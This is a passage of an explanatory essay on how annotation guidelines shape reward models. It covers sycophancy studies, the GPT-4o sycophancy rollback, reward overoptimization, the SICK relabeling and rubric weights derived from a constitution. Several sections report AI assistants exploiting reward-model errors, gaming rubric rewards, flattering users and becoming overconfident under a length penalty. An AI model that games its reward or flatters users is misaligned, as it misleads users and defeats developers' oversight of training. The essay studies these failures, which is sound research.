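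Evidence from October 2026 suggests that reward models need the prompt for some purposes. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared the average score that models gave the answers to each prompt with the average rating from people. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, but fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. This doesn't contradict the result from Mao and colleagues, who measured the gap between two answers to the same prompt, not the average score of all the answers to it.

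Developers can also train a reward model to give more weight to the question. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to reconstruct the prompt from the answer, reasoning that an answer that addresses a question should reveal what the question was. Adding the reconstruction error to the training loss raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22 to 86.83 percent. The method had trouble with refusals, which can look off-topic even when they are the right reply to a dangerous request, so the researchers switched the signal off when it conflicted too strongly with the human label.

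### Agreement with the user

A reward model needs the prompt to detect the user's beliefs, and it may then reward answers that repeat them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of those choices, and raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6 percentage points when other features were equal.

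They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored an answer that endorsed the user's mistake above a brief correction 95 percent of the time. A fuller correction that explained the facts did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher almost half the time. Anthropic had told its crowdworkers to reward honesty but hadn't specifically told them to watch for answers that agreed with the user.

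OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said this feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it believed the changes as a whole had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user liked an answer's advice or its compliments. Unlike guided annotators, users had no written standard, usually saw one answer instead of two, and left a label only if they felt like it.

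OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, so the guideline had no gap there. But the users who clicked the thumbs buttons weren't applying the Model Spec, so the rule didn't shape their labels. The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy, since OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

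The checks before release missed the problem for a similar reason. Results from automated tests were good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

### What a better guideline could fix

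These patterns have several causes, and rewriting the guideline would remove only some of them.

| Cause | Example | Would a clearer guideline help? |
|---|---|---|
| The guideline omits a criterion | Annotators reward length because nothing tells them not to | Yes, if they can follow the rule |
| The data covers some cases poorly | MultiNLI has few non-entailed pairs with complete overlap | Only if it also governs which examples to collect |
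| The training loss ignores something | Bradley-Terry training can succeed without the prompt | No |
| The pretrained model has its own leanings | A reward model favours text from the model it came from | No |

Some instructions now deal with length and formatting explicitly. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives judges a list of things to ignore, including tone, bullet points, word count, the order of the answers and even the language of the reply. The language rule conflicts with NVIDIA's, which deducts two points for an English reply to a Chinese request. Either rule alone produces consistent labels, but a developer who mixes data from both will train a reward model on contradictory standards.

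An instruction to ignore length also can't correct an imbalance in the answers. Suppose annotators judge only accuracy, but the more accurate answer happens to be longer in 80 percent of the pairs. The reward model could still learn to prefer length, although no annotator did. To separate accuracy from length, the developer has to add accurate short answers and inaccurate long ones, just as McCoy and colleagues added pairs with high overlap and no entailment.

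The training loss causes a different problem when developers use reward models to pick the best answers from a collection covering many prompts. Bradley-Terry training uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the model never learns whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some small models to match people's average rating for each prompt and others without that target. The models without it ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better, at 76.1 against 75.3 percent for the larger size. But when each model selected the top 30 percent of the whole collection, the answers chosen by the models without the target were worse by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4. More careful annotation would not have closed that gap, because the loss discards information about how answers to different prompts compare.

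Other leanings are present before annotators label any data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank answers from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for the source of the preference data. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) studied sycophancy in pretrained models as a simulated user pressed harder for agreement. The models' attention to words that signal authority kept increasing relative to their attention to words that state facts, although the facts in the prompt stayed the same. Preference labels could counteract such a tendency only if annotators reliably prefer the answer that resists the pressure.

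### What optimization does to a small error

The comparison with entailment no longer holds once training of the assistant begins. Researchers score an entailment classifier on a fixed set of pairs, so a classifier that relies on a shortcut gets only the pairs where the shortcut fails wrong. Training an assistant against a reward model changes the assistant's answers to raise their score, so the assistant will shift towards any answers that the reward model overrates.

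Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a flourish that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. In a test on random pairs, about 2 percent of the pairs have the flourish in exactly one answer, so the error lowers accuracy by at most two points. If a developer instead generates 100 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, at least one of them will contain the flourish with probability 1 − 0.99^100. The flourish therefore appears in about 63 percent of the answers the developer keeps.

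Reinforcement learning can magnify an error even more. It rewards the assistant for high-scoring answers and penalizes it for drifting from its starting point. In theory, the assistant that best balances the two multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula and sets β to 0.02 in its experiments. With that value, if two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model overrates one by 0.1 points, that answer ends up exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the other. The same error changes the reward model's predicted preference only from 50 percent to 52.5 percent. Real training stops well short of this theoretical optimum, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

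Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human labels throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores as the gold standard instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized an assistant against these smaller models. The assistant's score from the small model kept rising, while its gold score rose at first and then fell, a decline called overoptimization.

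When the developer simply keeps the best of n answers, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the assistant has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty above). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d reached 2.5 and return to its starting value when d reached 5. For reinforcement learning, the second term contains the logarithm of d instead of d. Larger reward models and more training data allowed more improvement before the decline.

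The same gold model produced every label in this experiment, so annotators could not disagree and the meaning of "better" was not ambiguous. The assistant still found answers that the small models overrated. So even a perfect guideline would not prevent overoptimization, though an imperfect one gives the assistant more errors to exploit.

Later work has tried to identify the exploited features and detect exploitation. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues trace the problem mainly to reward models that compute scores from features irrelevant to human preferences. A related paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), finds that exploitative answers lie far from normal ones in the reward model's internal representation, so a developer could watch for them during training.

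Averaging several reward models also helps, but *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites earlier research finding that it doesn't eliminate the problem because the models often make the same mistakes. Models trained on judgments from the same annotators under the same guideline would be especially likely to all favor longer responses.

Correcting a known bias can push the assistant towards another one. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small assistant against a strong reward model and subtracted points for every token it wrote. Raising the penalty from zero to its highest level shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the assistant's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.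 Dropping hedges probably raised the assistant's score in two ways, by shortening its answers and by making them sound more confident, which reward models tend to favour.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and answer length would have judged the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference learning and found too little reported about any of them to rule out such a substitution. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together, in answers the assistant writes after training against the corrected reward model.

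Sycophancy belongs on that list because it is linked to length. The researchers analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, which suggests that a penalty on length could also reward siding with the user. In their own training runs, though, the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

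## Does a more detailed definition of helpfulness change what reward models learn?

A developer whose reward model favours long or flattering answers can rewrite the guideline and collect new labels. Annotators may then agree more often, they may apply a different standard that changes the reward model's target, and the resulting assistant may behave better, but none of these outcomes guarantees the others. Annotators told always to prefer the shorter answer would agree almost perfectly on a new target, and the assistant would get worse.

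A clean test would change only the guideline, collect two sets of labels for the same items, and train a model on each set. Entailment researchers have nearly done this with a data set called SICK.

### Relabeling SICK

SICK, a dataset from 2014, contains 9,927 pairs of simple sentences. The sentences are simplified picture captions and variants generated from them by rule, for instance by adding a negation. Five crowdworkers labeled each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, with a short example of each label but no detailed guideline.

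Crowdworkers labeling SICK marked many pairs as contradictory in one direction but not the other, although two sentences that contradict each other do so in either order. Aikaterini-Lida Kalouli and her colleagues rechecked about 3,000 pairs and changed 409 labels. Another team reviewed the changes, and *MonaLog* (2019) reports that the two teams agreed on only 246 pairs. In *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (2019), Kalouli, Buis and colleagues ran a small annotation experiment on SICK and traced part of the problem to the guidelines.

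*Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes how members of both teams then relabeled the whole corpus together. They first ran five logic-based programs on it and kept the original label wherever enough of the programs' answers matched it. Annotators labeled the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand, which took two years. They began with 345 practice pairs, discussed every disagreement and wrote a new rule where they needed one.

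Some of the rules worked well. Annotators ignored tense, as in the first RTE challenge. When possible, they assumed that both sentences described the same people at the same moment. They marked a contradiction if two activities were very unlikely to happen at once. "The man is fasting" therefore contradicts "The man is eating", but "The woman is walking" doesn't contradict "The woman is dancing", because she could be doing both.

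Other pairs were hard to settle with any rule. A woman cutting a tomato may be cutting it into squares, but most people would infer that she is slicing it. A rule for such cases has to favour either logic or ordinary usage, and Kalouli and colleagues thought that neither was wrong. Instead of requiring a single label, they let annotators label a pair twice, once as a logician would and once as a "person on the street" would. For example, "A group of people is on a beach" doesn't logically entail that they are near the sea, because lakes have beaches too, so the pair gets the logical label "neutral" and the common-sense label "entailment". The new scheme collects both kinds of judgment, whereas PARC and Manning had argued over which one to collect.

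Kappa for the logical labels on the hand-labeled pairs was a respectable 0.635, but the researchers reported no figure for the abandoned single-label scheme, so we can't tell whether agreement rose. They expected opinions to vary on the common-sense labels, but annotators disagreed on only 15 pairs. The annotators were the researchers themselves, though, and a crowd would probably have disagreed more.

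The change of target is easier to see. Of the 3,138 pairs, 1,176 got a logical label that differed from the original, including about a hundred that the team set aside as ungrammatical or absurd. The largest group, 699 pairs, changed from neutral to contradiction. In one of them, some people are walking on a beach in the text and sitting on it in the hypothesis. Under the common-sense labels, 713 pairs made the same change, so the cause was probably the rule that both sentences describe the same people at the same moment. Only 307 pairs got different labels from logic and common sense, so the choice that researchers had debated since 2005 affected fewer labels than this rule did.

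Kalouli and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on each set of labels. The table shows its accuracy on the 149 test pairs whose logical and common-sense labels differ.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy against logical labels | Accuracy against common-sense labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2% | 48.4% |
| Logical | 49.8% | 38.1% |
| Common-sense | 35.5% | 49.5% |

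The model learned part of the difference between the two definitions, even though the labels differed on at most 158 of its 4,500 training pairs. It learned nearly the same thing from the original labels as from the common-sense ones, which suggests that crowdworkers without a guideline had mostly used common sense.

It is less clear whether the new labels made models better. RoBERTa scored 90.5 percent on the whole test set when trained and tested on the original labels, 87.9 percent with logical labels for both, and 87.4 percent with common-sense labels for both. These scores measure three different tasks, so the drop doesn't mean the relabeling failed. Outside data allows a fairer comparison. On the two MultiNLI test sets, RoBERTa scored 51.4 and 52.7 percent after training on the original SICK labels, and 57.3 and 59.7 percent after training on the common-sense labels. But BERT, the older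 model, did slightly worse with the new labels. Today's language models are far larger, and nobody would train one on 4,500 caption pairs to teach it inference, but a developer who fine-tunes one on labels still has to decide whose standard those labels follow.

Scores can also rise simply because the labels contain fewer mistakes. *Noise in Relation Classification Dataset TACRED* (2023) describes the relabeling of another data set, used to train and test models that identify how two people or organisations are related. Crowdworkers with improved guidelines changed 22.1 percent of the labels, and the models' scores rose by 13 percent on average. The relabeling changed the test answers as well as the training data, so the gain shows that the new labels were easier to predict, probably because they contained fewer mistakes.

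Testing annotators on a guideline doesn't fill its gaps. For a Japanese version of SICK, *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity* (2022) kept the original definitions but required annotators to get ten test questions right. All three annotators then agreed on 70.1 percent of the pairs. Even a data set built on formal logic can have such gaps. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrected 8.4 percent of the labels in FOLIO, where a program can check each conclusion against the premises. Some conclusions followed only with background knowledge that the premises left out, and nobody had said whether to assume it. The correctors wrote out the missing knowledge and tagged the pairs that needed it.

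### Asking for a judgment or for a rule

In 2022, Paul Röttger and three co-authors named the two kinds of instruction. Descriptive labeling asks annotators for their own judgment, so disagreement shows how their views differ. Prescriptive labeling asks them to apply a stated rule, so disagreement means that someone made a mistake or that the rule is unclear. They advised dataset builders to choose one and say which. In their experiment, people labeling possibly hateful posts agreed far more when given a detailed prescriptive guideline than when asked for their own view. The guideline increased agreement on its chosen definition of hate speech, but that doesn't show whether the definition was a good one.

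Anthropic's 2022 instructions were mostly descriptive, while NVIDIA's rules for HelpSteer3 were mostly prescriptive. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT mixed the two, so when two of OpenAI's contractors disagreed, the labels didn't show whether one had misapplied a rule or they preferred different answers.

People also apply a rule differently from the way they report the facts it depends on. *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (Balagopalan et al., 2023) tested this with pictures of clothing, meals and dogs, and with online comments. Some participants answered factual questions, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, without knowing about any rule. Others read a rule, such as a building's ban on aggressive dogs, and said whether the dog broke it. The factual answers should in principle settle whether the rule was broken, but participants found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly,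 and models trained on the factual labels flagged more violations than people who had read the rule.

The difference matters to developers who build an overall score from narrow questions. Suppose annotators report whether an answer contains an unsupported claim, and a formula penalizes every answer that does. If the annotators had instead decided whether the answer deserved a penalty, they might have let a trivial claim pass. A reward model trained on the formula's scores would be stricter than those annotators would have endorsed.

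### Training people to judge by a rule

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how participants chose between short routes that a delivery vehicle took across a grid. In the version the paper uses as an example, each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50.

A person can judge a route by the points collected along it or by how good the decisions were. Suppose one route goes three squares away from the goal and picks up three coins, while another goes three squares towards the goal and picks up none. The first earns 0 points and the second −3, so the first wins on points. But the first vehicle is now six squares further from the goal than the second and will finish with three points fewer overall, so the second route shows better decisions. The learning algorithm has to be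 built on the assumption that people use one of these standards, and if they use the other, it will infer the wrong values.

The researchers taught ten people to compare points collected and another ten to compare decisions, while a control group got no such training. Both trained groups followed their assigned standard significantly more closely than the control group did. The researchers then learned a reward function from each group's choices and checked how often it led to near-optimal driving. Training people to compare decisions helped, but training them to compare points gave comparatively poor results even though they followed that standard well, apparently because their choices were consistent with too many different reward functions.

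In a new game with a spaceship, people who had learned to count points still did so, but people who had learned to compare decisions were no closer to that standard than the control group. The researchers suspect that the harder rule had tired them out. People in the control groups also already leaned towards judging decisions, which left less room for improvement.

Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking people which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which they preferred, shifted their choices significantly towards counting points, with nine people in each group. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" produced no significant shift. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to encourage one standard significantly increased people's use of another.

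These experiments show that instructions can change the target and sometimes the trained system's behavior. The researchers set the true rewards themselves and could check the results against those rewards, which no helpfulness study can do. The standards they compared also differ mainly over sequences of decisions. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge, most preference labeling for assistants concerns a single reply, where these differences largely disappear.

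### Detailed guidelines for AI annotators

If people get tired of long rules, an AI annotator might do better. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 model, to judge the same answers under six kinds of instruction. It then used the labels to train an assistant by direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without building a separate reward model. Before this training, the assistant averaged 34.03 on five test suites.

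| What the AI annotator had to do | Assistant's average score |
|---|---|
| Score one answer at a time, with no guideline | 43.45 |
| Compare two answers, with no guideline | 41.47 |
| Compare two answers and explain the choice | 41.75 |
| Compare two answers with a coarse guideline | 41.30 |
| Compare with a coarse guideline and explain | 41.23 |
| Compare with a fine-grained guideline and explain | 40.33 |

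The fine-grained guideline gave the worst result of the six, 0.9 points below the coarse one. He et al. think the checklist narrowed what the annotator, a language model, paid attention to, and they recommend simple instructions that rely on the model's judgment. Manning took the same position about relying on the judgment of untrained people.

The result is weaker evidence about guidelines in general. Language models wrote the fine-grained guidelines, one for each type of task, so the result may reflect the guidelines' quality rather than their level of detail. The coarse guideline made a difference of only 0.2 to 0.5 points. Newer models also follow long instructions more reliably than Llama 3.1 did. The comparison used the assistant's test scores, which can't show whether the guidelines made the labels more consistent or moved them towards a different idea of a good answer.

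*Skywork-Reward-V2* found that giving human annotators more guidance helped, but other things changed along with the guidance. The same people labeled three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, and the researchers added each set to the training data of a reward model that averaged 71.0 on benchmarks.

- When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the average rose to 71.4.
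- When they also saw notes on each pair, including the qualities a good answer should have and a guideline written for that pair, it rose to 72.1.
- When they followed the full protocol, which added search engines and AI assistants, it rose to 74.2.

Adding the notes brought a gain of 0.7 points. But the three sets of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabeled them, so the gain may be mostly chance. The full protocol brought a larger gain. It had more detailed rules, but it also required annotators to search the web to check factual claims and to test code by having an AI assistant run it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the tools, but the tools seem the likelier cause, because an annotator who can look up a date needs less help from a definition of accuracy.

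The project also had people relabel the verified pairs without AI tools. They matched the existing label on 81 percent of objective pairs and 76 percent of subjective ones, while AI annotators that saw similar human-labeled examples matched it on 93 and 84 percent. Because the existing labels came from the project's own protocol, these figures measure how well each kind of annotator reproduced that standard, not how well the standard reflects what users want.

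That standard was sometimes the opposite of the one behind the original data. The researchers took public preference pairs that their process had discarded, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and added the swapped pairs to the training data. Their best model's average benchmark score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. So on many of these pairs, the swapped labels matched the benchmarks' standard better than the original labels did. The researchers did not check the swapped pairs closely and warn that some may be noisy.

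In an early experiment from the same project, the researchers mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, and reward models tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. Writing down in advance which preference each pair was supposed to express helped to avoid this. The researchers left the finding out of their main results because they had not studied it enough, but it is what one would expect if a model has to fit contradictory labels and isn't given the reason for either.

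Under this protocol, annotators judged each pair by the qualities listed for it instead of by their own preference, and the researchers acknowledge that this may miss what minorities want. The researchers also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that an annotator couldn't decide. Their method therefore works best where people disagree least about what "helpful" means.

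### A constitution as 329 criteria

An ordinary reward model gives no reason for its scores, so a developer can't easily tell whether it has learned the guideline. Rubrics make this easier to check. For *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, then revised them over several rounds. Each criterion covers one behavior, such as overstating certainty. Overly harsh and overly soft feedback have separate criteria, so that a higher score on a criterion always means more of the same behavior.

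A rubric also needs weights, because the constitution doesn't specify how much each behavior should count. Developers usually set them by hand. Gaebler and colleagues estimated them instead, using 89 criteria that varied enough in their tests. They had three open models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, rank sets of answers with the constitution as a guide and score the same answers on the criteria. They then found the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. The reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its scores:

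reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

The constitution discourages sycophancy, so sycophancy should have a negative weight. Its weight was negative for GPT-OSS, close to zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. All three models worked from the same text, yet Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy.

The sign of a weight can change which response scores higher. Suppose two reviews of a user's poem differ only in helpfulness, which has a weight of 1, and sycophancy, which has a weight of +0.2. A flattering review rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for sycophancy gets 3.8 points, while a frank one rated 3.5 and 0 gets 3.5. If a developer changes the sycophancy weight to −0.2, the flattering review falls to 2.2 and the frank one scores higher.

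The positive weight on flattery doesn't prove that Gemma ranked answers higher because they were flattering. Those answers may have had some other quality that Gemma favored and the rubric measured poorly, and Gemma did the scoring as well as the ranking. But the weight is a warning sign that an ordinary reward model can't provide, and the researchers could act on it without collecting new labels.

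They trained each model on the answers that scored highest under a stronger penalty for sycophancy, then asked it to rate the same piece of writing after the user had said that they liked it or disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, even on written arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the models' sycophancy scores were imprecise. The constitution alone had not been enough for Gemma. A more explicit target did lead to better behavior in this case, but only after someone had inspected the weights and overruled one of them.

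For other criteria, it isn't obvious whether the weight should be positive or negative, or how large it should be. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful on prompts where the more helpful answer was less safe. A developer can use the rubric to set that trade-off but still has to decide where to set it.

A rubric can also keep out a bias that its criteria can't express. The researchers altered preference labels so that they increasingly favoured stereotyped job recommendations, such as steering women towards jobs held mostly by women. Standard reward models learned the bias and passed it on to models trained with them. The rubric-based ones mostly didn't, because their criterion recorded whether an answer treated men and women differently but not which group it favoured.

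### Can rules be too detailed?

Critics of detailed rules can point to several of these results. Llama 3.1 produced less useful labels when it had a checklist, and people who learned to count points supplied worse data because they followed their instructions. A rule can replace good judgment with unnecessary calculation. But unguided judgment also causes distortions, such as the preference of Anthropic's crowdworkers for answers with dead links. A rule is most useful when a developer knows of a particular error and annotators can check for it.

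A rubric also gives no weight to faults that nobody foresaw, whereas an annotator who compares whole answers can still object to them. Gaebler and colleagues warn that a rubric doesn't directly control any behavior it omits, and that training may push the model towards that behavior. They tried to reduce this risk by making their rubric broad, and they selected answers from a fixed pool instead of using reinforcement learning, which puts more pressure on a model to find loopholes. They cite other research showing that models can exploit rubric rewards under that pressure. A catch-all criterion, such as "overall helpfulness" in HelpSteer3, can cover unforeseen faults, but it leaves "helpfulness" undefined again.

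Even detailed rules need interpretation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Buyl and others, which found that annotators have substantial discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and use it differently. Published specifications also leave room for interpretation. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (October 2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated scenarios that forced an assistant to choose between two legitimate values. Twelve leading models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 of them. Wide divergence was a good predictor of a problem in the specifications, such as contradictory principles or an ambiguous one. For instance, a rule to assume that users mean well can conflict with a rule against giving dangerous help.

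Contradictions in a specification are a reason to test it before annotators use it, much as Kalouli and colleagues tried their rules on 345 practice pairs. They are a weaker reason to have no specification, because the conflicts would still exist and each annotator or model would resolve them privately. Zhang and colleagues could find the contradictions only because developers had written the principles down.

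Still, Kalouli and colleagues concluded that no guideline, however specific, would remove every disagreement about inference, and there is little reason to expect more from a guideline about helpfulness. Their double labels suggest another approach, in which annotators mark which answer better does what the user literally asked and, separately, which better serves what the user evidently wanted. If someone asks for a one-sentence summary of a contract that contains an unusual penalty clause, the first label might go to a one-sentence summary and the second to a two-sentence summary that mentions the clause. Kalouli and colleagues estimated that labeling each pair both ways takes about one and a half times as long. The developer would also have to decide which label to train on, but could do so after seeing how often the two differ.
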